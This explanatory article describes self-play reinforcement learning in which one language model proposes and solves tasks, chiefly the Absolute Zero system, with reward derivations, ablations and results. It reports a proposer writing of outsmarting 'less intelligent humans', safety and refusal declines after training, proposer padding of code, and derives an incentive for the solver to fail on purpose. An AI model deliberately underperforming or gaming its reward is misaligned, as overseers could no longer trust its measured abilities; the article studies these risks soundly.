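# Self-play in which one language model proposes tasks and solves them

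## How reinforcement learning works when a model sets its own tasks

In proposer–solver self-play, a language model learns from tasks it writes itself. As the proposer, it writes a task, such as asking what a given small program outputs. It then attempts the task as the solver. A verifier, which is an external program such as a Python interpreter or a proof checker, checks whether each attempt is correct. A training algorithm then adjusts the model based on how it did in both roles. Papers also call the proposer the challenger, conjecturer or teacher, and the solver the student, reasoner or executor.

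Language models get better at reasoning when they practise on questions with checkable answers, but people have had to write or collect those questions. Self-play is attractive because the model can supply them itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Absolute Zero* that the supply of questions from people may not keep up, and that these questions may have little to teach a model that surpasses humans. They trained models on coding tasks that the models proposed for themselves, with no outside questions or answers. Other groups have since applied the idea to mathematics, software repair and theorem proving. How well it works depends heavily on what the model is rewarded for when it proposes tasks and when it solves them.

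### From a reward to a change in the weights

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling step picks one. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, a rule for choosing actions, written π. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because sampling is random, ten attempts at the same question can give different answers, some right and some wrong.

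When an answer is complete, the verifier returns a reward R(y), which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training aims to raise the average reward over the model's own sampled answers. The obstacle is that nobody can differentiate a Python interpreter. There is no way to ask how a slightly different set of weights would change its verdict on a given answer, because the verdict does not depend on the weights at all. Only the probability of producing that answer does. The policy gradient exploits this. Using the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, it turns the gradient of the average reward into something that sampling can estimate:

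gradient of average reward = average, over sampled answers, of R(y) × ∇log π(y|x)

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make answer y more likely. So the algorithm samples some answers, scores them with the verifier, and raises the probability of each in proportion to its score. It doesn't need to know how the verifier computes the scores.

In this raw form the rule is noisy. Wrong answers contribute nothing to the update, and right answers are reinforced equally whether the question was trivial or very hard. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward, and use the difference, called the advantage, in place of the raw reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because its effects on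 all the possible answers cancel out, and that it can reduce the noise considerably. Answers that score above the baseline become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely.

PPO, the older standard method, trained a second network of similar size just to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses far less compute. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward, which serves as the baseline, from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It assigns the result, called the advantage, to every token of the answer. By mid-2026, according to *RLVP* (2026), reinforcement learning for language-model agents had largely converged on methods of this family.

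Take one task and eight attempts, of which the verifier accepts two. The fraction of accepted attempts, 0.25, is the solve rate. It is also the average reward of the group, so it serves as the baseline. The standard deviation of two ones and six zeros is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong attempt has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The same arithmetic for other outcomes gives:

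| Correct out of 8 | Solve rate | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Average size of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

### Tasks that teach the solver nothing

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. The computing time spent on the attempts is then wasted. The weights change only if the method also applies a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

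This is a problem even with human-written questions. *DAPO* (2025) found that the number of questions with a perfect score kept growing during training, so fewer and fewer questions in each batch contributed to training. It addressed this by discarding questions with a solve rate of 0 or 1 and sampling more until the batch was full.

Tasks close to the extremes are nearly as wasteful. A solve rate from eight attempts only estimates the solver's true probability of success, P. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses the formula P^G + (1−P)^G for the chance that a group of G attempts is unanimous, meaning that all succeed or all fail. For a group of eight, this chance is about 66% when the true success probability is 5%, and below 1% when it is 50%. The average size of the advantage also peaks at a solve rate of one half, as the table shows and as *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives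 in general. There is some evidence that favouring such tasks speeds up training. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) prioritised questions on which the model's success varied most from attempt to attempt, and training ran about three times faster.

A large update does not always improve the model, though. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how a small model did on eight attempts at each, then trained on each group separately. Medium problems gave the largest gains, and easy ones gave smaller, steady gains. Hard problems, which the model had failed all eight times before training, gave the smallest, and training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full dataset. Some of the hard problems were harmful. When the solver finally gets one of them right, that single success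 receives the +2.65 in the table, often without any valid reasoning behind it. On one geometry problem, the model just printed the right number. A verifier that checks only final answers rewards such a shortcut as if it were a valid solution, and training then reinforces it. The experiments covered only small models and mathematics, but the finding matters for self-play because many proposer rewards are highest for tasks that the solver almost never gets right.

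The zeros at the two ends come from the group baseline, and a different estimator can avoid them. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares several methods that extract a signal from groups where every attempt failed. One of them, LENS, penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it. Zhao and colleagues average over all attempts of the same role and task type instead of using a per-question baseline, so a task that the solver always gets right can still produce a positive advantage. A task that it always gets wrong produces eight negative advantages, which discourage those eight answers without indicating a better one.

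### One model, two prompts, one round

In many of these systems the proposer and the solver are the same set of weights. Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, put it plainly for their own coding system: the teacher and the student share all parameters and differ only in the prompt. One prompt template asks for a new task, the other contains a task and asks for a solution. A round with a programming task goes roughly like this:

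1. The model receives the proposer prompt, which often includes a few earlier tasks with a request for something different. It writes a short Python function and an input.
2. The interpreter runs the function on the input. If the function crashes, or gives different outputs on repeated runs, the proposal fails validation. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer, so neither role has to supply it.
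3. The model receives the solver prompt, which contains the function and the input but not the output, and makes several attempts at predicting the output.
4. The verifier compares each attempt with the recorded output. Each attempt scores 1 or 0, and the solve rate over all of them determines the proposer's reward.
5. The training algorithm converts both kinds of reward into advantages and updates the weights. The next round starts with the new weights in both roles.

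The solver's reward changes the probability of the tokens in the answers, and the proposer's reward changes the probability of the tokens in the task. No gradient flows from the answers back into the task. The solve rate is used only as a number in computing the proposer's reward, just as the interpreter's result is used for the solver's. The proposer's reward is then compared with the rewards for other proposals to calculate an advantage, so a reward of 0.75 gives a positive advantage only if the other tasks in the batch scored lower on average.

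Both updates change the same parameters, so training in one role can affect the other. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains a model to write and solve optimization problems, presents this as the main advantage of sharing parameters, because writing valid problems exercises the skills needed to solve them, and vice versa. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) formally describes the two roles as having different objectives: the solver maximizes its expected reward on the tasks it receives, while the proposer maximizes the difficulty of its tasks for the current solver. Sharing parameters is optional. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) start both roles from one theorem-proving model and then update two separate copies.

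### Why the proposer needs a reward

Prompting the proposer for tasks without training it is simpler, but the tasks do not improve as the solver does. When Bailey and colleagues froze their proposer, the solver quickly exhausted what it could learn from the proposer's problems. As more tasks reach a solve rate of 1, more groups produce no update.

The proposer has to learn too, and most systems train it with a reward that rises as the solver's success rate falls but drops to zero, or to a penalty, when every attempt fails. Rewarding the proposer whenever the solver succeeds would favour trivial tasks, and rewarding it whenever the solver fails would favour impossible ones. The difficulty reward keeps tasks near the limit of what the solver can do, but it does not ensure that they are worth doing, because a convoluted puzzle with no bearing on anything else can have the same solve rate as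 an instructive one. *CompassPlay* (2026) responds to this problem by tying the proposer's reward to the solver's progress on chosen target capabilities.

This problem did not arise in self-play for chess and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a single network, AlphaZero, that chose the moves for both players. At the end of each game, the rules scored the final position as a win, a draw or a loss. Both sides had the same aim, so what the network learned from playing one side also helped it play the other. The network always faced an equal opponent, which kept wins and losses roughly balanced however strong it became. Such games therefore tend to stay near the middle rows of the table above without anyone arranging it.

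Writing a task and solving it are different activities, and no rulebook defines a win for the proposer. A person has to design the proposer's reward, and a proposer that gets very good at earning it may still write tasks that don't help the solver.

### Earlier agents that set goals for other agents

Researchers were looking for a proposer reward that does not backfire long before large language models existed. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity*, traces his own attempts back to 1990. His first design had two neural networks: a controller that chose actions and a world model that predicted their consequences. The controller's reward was the world model's prediction error, so it learned to seek out situations that the model could not yet predict. This works in an orderly world, but an agent in front of a television showing white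 noise could stay there forever, collecting reward for errors that learning could not reduce. In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward to the improvement in the model's predictions, which is zero for both noise and anything already familiar. A 1997 version had two policies inside one agent that jointly designed small computational experiments and bet on the results, with the winner taking reward from the loser.

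*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) searches for pairs, each consisting of a new task and a modification of the solver. It accepts a pair only if the old solver fails the task, the modified solver succeeds, and the modified solver can still do everything the old one had learned. The search favours simple pairs that are quick to check. It never accepts an impossible task, because the modified solver must be able to do it.

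*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "asymmetric self-play". Its two agents, Alice and Bob, had separate parameters and took turns in a simple simulated world. Alice acted until she chose to stop, for example by walking through a maze and flipping a light switch. Bob then had to undo what she had done, or repeat it after the world was reset. Bob lost reward for every time step he took. Alice's reward was proportional to Bob's time minus her own, but never below zero, so her best strategy was to find the simplest task that Bob could not yet do. Because Alice set each task by carrying it out, Bob could always repeat it in principle, and could undo it as long as the world was reversible.

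One of their comparisons shows what the proposer's reward contributes. In a corridor of 25 positions, a version of Alice that moved at random helped Bob early in training but held him back later, because random walks seldom cover long distances and Bob never got to practise long journeys. The trained Alice began with easy tasks and made them harder as Bob improved. The corridor is a toy setting, but Bailey and colleagues' frozen proposer failed in much the same way nine years later.

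Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, dropped the requirement that the proposer perform the task itself. Their proposer designed whole environments, such as mazes. Placing obstacles at random produced mazes with little structure, and rewarding the designer for the learner's failures produced mazes whose goal nobody could reach. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner, the antagonist, which is on the designer's side. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the first learner's score. This difference estimates regret, the gap between what a learner achieved and what was achievable. In an impossible maze, both learners fail and the designer gets no reward. To reduce noise, both learners make several runs, and the reward is the antagonist's best score minus the first learner's average.

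Language-model systems mostly do without the antagonist. They can do this because the solver's own attempts can stand in for both learners. The best score among those attempts minus their average score is zero if all fail or all succeed, and one minus the solve rate otherwise. Absolute Zero gives its proposer this reward.

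## Absolute Zero: one model proposes and solves coding tasks

The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2025, applies this reward to puzzles about small Python programs. People wrote the prompts, the reward formulas and one example program, which returns its input.

### Three kinds of puzzle

Each task comes from a program, an input, and the output that the program produces from that input. The solver sees part of this triplet and has to work out the rest:

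- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output. This amounts to running the code by hand.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it.
- Induction: the solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs, and writes a program that fits them.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter computes the output. For induction, the proposer receives a program from an earlier task and writes ten inputs for it, along with a message to help the solver. The interpreter computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the ten input-output pairs, and has to write a program that also gives the right output for the other five, so a program that just lists the five visible cases would fail.

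In one of the published examples, the program replaces each number in a list according to a fixed key (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0, and 4 stays the same) and adds up the results. The first five pairs are [0] → 2, [1, 2, 3] → 4, [4, 1] → 7, [2, 1, 0] → 6 and [3, 0, 2, 4] → 7. If the solver guesses that the program replaces each number and adds the results, it has five equations in five unknowns, with exactly one solution. The message is only a request for the rule, so it gives almost no help. In another example, the message describes the whole function in words, so the solver only has to translate a sentence into code. The prompt tells the proposer not to put the code in the message but sets no limit on hints.

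In one abduction task, the proposer wrote a function that takes a list of numbers and a target. The function computes running totals along the list, looks for one that exceeds an earlier one by the target, and returns the earlier one. The interpreter ran it on the proposer's input and got 1. The solver then received the function and the output 1, without the input. It first tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After several more failures it tried [2, −1, 1] with the same target. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2, and the last exceeds the middle one by 1, so the function returns 1. The solver's input differed from the proposer's, but the verifier ran the function on it, got 1, and marked the answer correct. If two of eight attempts at this task succeeded, the proposer's reward would be 0.75.

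The verifier does not check the solver's reasoning. In one published induction attempt, the solver had to find a function that sorts a list, multiplies each element by a weight and adds up the products. While reasoning, it calculated a sum as 10 instead of 20 and suggested that the supplied outputs might contain errors. It still wrote the correct program, which is enough for full reward.

### From proposal to task

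A proposal must pass three checks before it becomes a task. As in the round described earlier, the program must run without an error and give the same output when run again. A filter also rejects programs that use certain Python modules, such as those that access the operating system, read the clock or generate random numbers.

These checks confirm that a task has an answer, but they don't measure its quality. For one abduction task, the proposer generated a description of a problem that "requires deep algorithmic reasoning", with code comments about reconstructing a matrix from a jumbled list. But the code fills the matrix using only the list's length and the positions of its elements, never their values, so any list of 20 items produces the required output. Zhao and colleagues print this as an example of a proposed task without mentioning the flaw.

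Valid tasks go into a buffer, with a separate one for each task type. Before training starts, the untrained model fills each buffer with 256 tasks. During training, the buffers have three uses:

1. The proposer's prompt for deduction and abduction contains six past tasks, drawn at random, with an instruction to write something different.
2. The programs for induction tasks come from the deduction and abduction buffers.
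3. If the proposer writes too few valid tasks to fill a batch, the solver practises on old ones.

A valid task enters the buffer regardless of its reward, so the six examples may include tasks that were trivial or that the solver never solved. Zhao and colleagues also tried favouring recent programs when choosing examples, and saw signs of collapse. In another test, they filled the initial buffer with programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Coding scores started higher but levelled off at about the same point as before, and mathematics scores were lower.

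### What each role earns

The solver attempts each new task eight times, and the proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. The highest possible reward is therefore 0.875, for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts. But the proposer can only influence how hard a task is, and chance decides how many of the eight attempts succeed. Suppose the solver's true probability of success is P. The average of 1 − s is then 1 − P. The rule departs from 1 − s only when all eight attempts fail, which would otherwise earn 1 and instead earns 0. This happens with probability (1 − P)⁸, so the expected reward is:

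expected proposer reward = (1 − P) − (1 − P)⁸

| True success probability | Expected proposer reward |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The reward peaks at a solve rate of about 26%, which is its target solve rate. This is well below the 50% at which a group of attempts gives the largest average advantage. A task that the solver gets right one time in ten earns the proposer almost as much reward as one it gets right half the time. The target depends on the number of attempts. It would be 50% with two attempts and about 17% with sixteen, because more attempts make at least one success on a very hard task more likely.

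A format rule modifies these rewards. A correct answer earns the solver 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5, and an answer in the wrong format earns −1. For the proposer, the right format includes passing the three checks, so a program that crashes earns −1, while a valid task that is trivial or impossible earns 0. This difference trains the proposer to write working programs even before it can predict their difficulty.

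The solver's reward does not depend on the quality of the tasks, while the proposer gains from the solver's failures. As a result, one role's reward was often low during training when the other's was high, a pattern Zhao and colleagues call "mildly adversarial". They argue that giving the proposer zero reward for unsolvable tasks keeps the relationship cooperative overall. They write the training objective as a weighted sum of the two rewards, though no gradient flows through the solve rate.

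Absolute Zero computes each advantage using a baseline and standard deviation from responses with the same role and task type. The two roles and three task types make six combinations, each with 64 prompts per batch. The combinations need separate baselines because their typical rewards differ. If proposals in a batch average 0.3 and the solver's answers average 0.8, a single baseline would be 0.55. Training would then discourage a proposal that earned 0.5, even though it was above the average for proposals. With a separate baseline of 0.3, that proposal gets a positive advantage.

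GRPO's separate baseline for each question would not work here, because the published settings use only one attempt per prompt in the update. The system uses the eight attempts to estimate the solve rate. A correct answer to a hard deduction task therefore gets the same advantage as a correct answer to an easy one in the same batch, whereas GRPO gives a large bonus to a rare success.

### What the proposer wrote

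The proposed programs became more complex and varied during training, although the model was not rewarded for either. Zhao and colleagues measured complexity with standard software metrics, and variety by how much new programs differed from the examples in the prompt. Adding rewards for complexity or variety made no significant difference to the results.

Some of the added complexity may have been padding. In induction tasks, the solver writes its own version of a program that the proposer wrote earlier. The proposer's version scored 0.27 higher on average on a scale of how hard code is to follow. Zhao and colleagues read this as the proposer making code look more complicated than it needed to be. The difference is small, but the difficulty reward does favour such padding if it makes the solver fail.

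The proposer's programs also contained hints for the solver. They often had comments explaining each step, and some had variables that revealed the answer. Zhao and colleagues removed the comments to make the tasks harder, but performance fell significantly. They attributed the drop to the loss of hints that had made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable, since the code was the proposer's only way to pass information to the solver. Removing the variables that revealed answers also reduced performance. The team suspected this was because the proposer was then rewarded for a program that a filter had altered, not the one it had written. The final system kept both the comments and the variables.

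This is consistent with how the proposer is rewarded. A hint can raise its reward from 0 to as much as 0.875 on a task that the solver would otherwise never solve, but lowers the reward on a task that the solver can already do half the time. However, the experiment does not show that the proposer learned to place hints selectively, because language models often comment their code without any such incentive.

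The team also tried to raise the difficulty by requiring some new programs to use earlier ones as components, expecting complexity to build up over time. But the model often wrote a program that called the earlier one and returned its result unchanged, which met the requirement without making the task harder.

### Results in 2025

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, including "coder" versions with extra training on code. Zhao and colleagues tested each model on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks that played no part in training, and took the average of the coding average and the mathematics average as the overall score. (B stands for billions of parameters.)

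| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7B coder scored 50.4, the highest of any comparable 7B model in the paper and 1.8 points above the best one trained on human-written questions. Zhao and colleagues point out that the gains grow with model size, but this growth comes entirely from mathematics. From the smallest model to the largest, the mathematics gains are 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points, while the coding gains are 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6, with no trend.

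Practice on Python puzzles helped surprisingly much with mathematics. Models that other groups had trained on human-written coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The puzzles may help because they require long step-by-step working, whatever the subject. But the coder models also started with low mathematics scores for their size. The 14B model began below the 7B model and ended above it, so part of its large gain may reflect ability it already had but did not show at first.

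The comparison with human-written questions depends on the starting model. The runner-up, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from the general 7B model and scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-written questions. Absolute Zero started from the same model and used no human-written questions, and it gained 7.0 points to reach 46.8. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model, which learned from over a million human-curated examples, scored 46.7.

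### How much the proposer's training matters

Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time, using the general 7B model, which scored 39.8 before training.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Train only the solver | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No past examples in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
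| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

Training only the solver produced 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained. The difficulty reward, the most distinctive part of the design, added the other 1.4 points, less than half as much as putting six old tasks in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training the proposer helps but may not be the most important factor for now. They suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other, as different tasks sometimes do when one model learns them together.

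A simpler possibility is that the difference is partly noise. Two of the six mathematics benchmarks are years of the AIME, an American school competition with 30 questions a year. Each AIME question is worth almost 0.3 points of the overall score, so five more correct answers would account for the whole 1.4-point difference. The paper gives one score for each version, with no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary.

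The proposer still changed in the solver-only version, because training the solver updated the weights that also wrote the tasks, and the examples in the proposer's prompt kept changing. Bailey and colleagues' frozen proposer could not change in these ways, and the solver soon exhausted its problems. The two results are compatible, since tasks may need to change as the solver improves even if a reward for difficulty adds little to that change over a short run.

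### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the model was proposing a task and, as the format requires, wrote out its thinking before the program. It planned an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function whose output would be extremely hard to predict. It wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and took it as a sign that such systems still need oversight. They mention several worrying instances but print only this one.

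The proposer's instructions explain much of the wording. They call for a program that requires deep algorithmic reasoning, refer to a "test subject" who will try to work out the answer, describe the exercise as an IQ test, and list difficulty among the criteria for judging the program. When the model describes its job as outsmarting someone, it is paraphrasing its assignment, though in an unpleasant tone. The model added the contempt for "less intelligent humans" itself, but a language model can pick up such phrases from science fiction or internet boasts.

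Training might still have strengthened this way of thinking. If the program that followed received a higher reward than the average proposal, the update made the whole response more likely, including the remark about humans. The published example omits the program and its reward, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

A single example shows that the model can produce such text under this prompt, but not how often it does so or whether training made it more common. A simple test would be to give the same prompt many times to both the original Llama model and the trained one, and count how often each produces such text. Even a clear increase would not show whether the model's behaviour changes outside the proposer role.

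### Safety after training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how models respond to harmful requests, which is one kind of behaviour outside that role. They took four Qwen2.5-based models that Zhao's team had trained and published, and compared each with its starting model on standard safety benchmarks. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench about 21,000. Other language models judged whether each response was safe. They also tested the two coder models on RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests for malicious code, and counted the share that each model clearly refused.

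| Starting model | HarmBench (% safe) | HEx-PHI (% safe) | SALAD-Bench (% safe) | RedCode-Gen (% refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B general | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| 14B general | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| 7B coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14B coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

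All fourteen comparisons show a decline. Most of the declines are between about 3 and 12 points, and some of the smaller ones could be due to chance if taken alone. The drop is far larger on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coder refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and only one afterwards. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training themselves for 200 steps on two 7B models, testing them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually over the run.

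The starting models are base models, which have not been trained to act as careful assistants, and they gave many unsafe responses from the start. A base model may give a confused answer to a harmful request, and a judge may count that answer as safe because it contains nothing usable. Training that makes answers more coherent could therefore lower the safety score without making the model more willing to do harm. This effect cannot explain the result on RedCode-Gen, where a response counts as a refusal only if the model clearly declines and writes no code.

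A likely explanation for that result is that Absolute Zero never rewards refusals. Every training prompt asks for code or an answer about code, and the model is penalized for refusing. The published settings also include no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the reward does nothing to preserve behaviors that the training tasks don't exercise. If this is right, training on any large set of harmless coding tasks would cause the same problem, and the contest between proposer and solver has little to do with it.

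Two further checks by Shao and colleagues support the same conclusion. They examined the model's generated tasks and solutions and found nothing explicitly harmful. They then collected all the correctly solved tasks from a self-play run and trained a fresh copy of the 7B coder to imitate the solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than after self-play, which lowered it to 63.5%. They suggest that "optimization pressure" may be the root cause, but both methods involve optimization, so the comparison does little to support that. It does show that the safe rate can fall without a difficulty reward, as long as the model trains on this kind of material.

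Ordinary reasoning training can do similar damage. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that a model's harmfulness score rose from 16.7 to 60.4 after training on reasoning, before any new safety training. The models and tests differ, so that rise does not show that self-play is safer. A fair comparison would train the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning on human-written coding tasks, for the same number of steps, and then run the same benchmarks. Shao and colleagues did not include this comparison, so it is unclear whether training on self-proposed tasks makes a model less safe than training on human-written ones.

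To repair the damage, they trained the general 7B model after self-play on 1,000 pairs of responses, teaching it to prefer the safe one in each pair. Its safe rate on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering most of the loss from the original 64.0%. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) had more success with a different reasoning model. Including as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety in its training reduced the success rate of harmful requests to a low level, with no loss of reasoning ability. The drawback of such a repair for Absolute Zero is that the safety examples have to come from outside the system, because a Python interpreter can check what a program returns but not whether the program should have been written.

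## Which role's reward the shared weights follow

In Absolute Zero, a correct answer raises the solver's reward and usually lowers the proposer's, and both rewards update the same weights. So the model might learn to fail some tasks as the solver because those failures raise its reward as the proposer. Whether training encourages this depends on a detail of the update that the published objective does not show.

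### The gradient of the written objective

Zhao and colleagues write their objective as the expected proposer reward plus λ times the expected solver reward, where λ sets the balance between the two. To see what maximizing this sum exactly would involve, ignore the format penalties and suppose that every proposed task is valid. If the solver's true probability of success on a task is P, its expected reward is P. The proposer's expected reward with n attempts is F(P) = (1 − P) − (1 − P)ⁿ, as in the last section. The objective is then:

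J = average, over proposed tasks, of F(P) + λP

Changing the weights affects J by changing which tasks the model writes and by changing P on each of them. The product rule and the identity ∇π = π ∇log π split the gradient of J into four terms. In the table, R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and F′(P) = n(1 − P)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 is the slope of F. The full gradient is the sum of the four expressions, averaged over sampled tasks and answers.

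| Text that becomes more or less likely | What it gets credit for | Expression | In the usual update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The proposer's reward | F(P) × ∇log π(task) | Yes |
| Task | The solver's later success | λP × ∇log π(task) | No |
| Answer | The solver's reward | λR × ∇log π(answer given task) | Yes |
| Answer | Its effect on the proposer's reward | F′(P) × R × ∇log π(answer given task) | No |

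The two terms marked "No" are cross terms, which credit one role's text with the other role's reward. The cross term for answers is the dangerous one. When P is above the proposer's target solve rate, F′(P) is negative, so this term makes correct answers less likely.

### When failing would pay

The following calculation uses the simplified rewards and is not from Zhao and colleagues' paper. In a group of eight attempts, the first success raises the proposer's reward from 0 to 0.875, and each further success lowers it by 0.125, down to 0 when all eight succeed. Each success also raises the solver's average reward by 0.125, which is multiplied by λ in the sum. With λ = 0.5, each success after the first therefore adds 0.0625 to the sum through the solver's reward and subtracts 0.125 through the proposer's. With λ = 1, the two changes cancel.

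The best outcome for λ below 1 would be exactly one success in eight. The solver can't arrange that, because the model samples its attempts independently. Training can only adjust P. Setting the slope of F(P) + λP to zero gives the best value:

(1 − P)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − λ) / n

With λ = 0, this is the proposer's own target solve rate, 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)), or about 26% for eight attempts. Other values of λ give the following results:

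| λ | Success probability that maximizes the sum | Sum at that probability | Sum if the solver always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 47% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the full gradient with λ = 0.5, a solver able to answer every question would maximize the summed reward by getting about two-thirds of its attempts wrong. At λ = 1 the sum simplifies to 1 − (1 − P)⁸, which always rises with P, so failing on purpose never increases it. But the sum rises very little once P is high, and going from 50% to 100% adds only 0.004.

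Raising λ to 1 or more would reward the proposer for trivial tasks. The full gradient credits a task with the same sum, F(P) + λP, and at λ = 1 that sum is largest for tasks the solver always gets right. Since values below 1 would reward the solver for failing, no choice of λ makes the full gradient of this objective train both roles as intended.

### What the usual update leaves out

In practice, the training code treats each reward as a fixed number and applies it only to the text written by the role that earned it, so both cross terms disappear.

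*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows this separation in its algorithm. One model plays both roles in a search task. The proposer starts from a known answer and writes a question that leads to it, and the solver must find that answer with a search engine. In the stated objective, the proposer minimizes the solver's accuracy and the solver maximizes it. One set of weights can't do both to the same number. The algorithm instead updates the weights with the solver's text and rewards, and then with the proposer's text and rewards.

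Lu and colleagues also wanted the two roles to cooperate. The solver should be able to answer the question when given the documents the proposer found, since otherwise the question is probably faulty. Rewarding the proposer when the solver succeeded this way would have added something like the cross term for tasks. But Lu and colleagues found it inefficient to optimize for cooperation and competition together, so they instead filtered out questions the solver can't answer even with the documents.

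Two-player games are an even clearer example. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a single model to play both sides of games in which one player's return is always the negative of the other's. The two returns sum to zero whatever the moves, so the full gradient of the sum is also zero, and a model that followed it would learn nothing. As *Stratagem* (2026) writes it out, SPIRAL's update weights each player's turns by that player's own advantage. This makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, even though the same weights produced both.

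*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that the two roles' contributions cancel exactly if an implementation scores every output once as each player and normalizes all the scores in a single group. For example, an output with an advantage of +2 in one role has an advantage of −2 in the other. The theorem does not cover systems that normalize the roles separately, as Absolute Zero does.

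Some systems do not train the solver on the attempts that determine the proposer's reward. *Survive or Collapse* samples eight fresh attempts to estimate a task's difficulty and trains the solver on separate groups of sixteen. A wrong answer among the eight can raise the proposer's reward, but the model is not trained on that answer.

### Why λ has no effect

Even the terms that remain do not depend on λ in Absolute Zero, because it normalizes each role's rewards separately. Multiplying all the solver's rewards by λ multiplies both the average and the standard deviation by λ, so it cancels:

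(λr − λ × average) / (λ × standard deviation) = (r − average) / standard deviation

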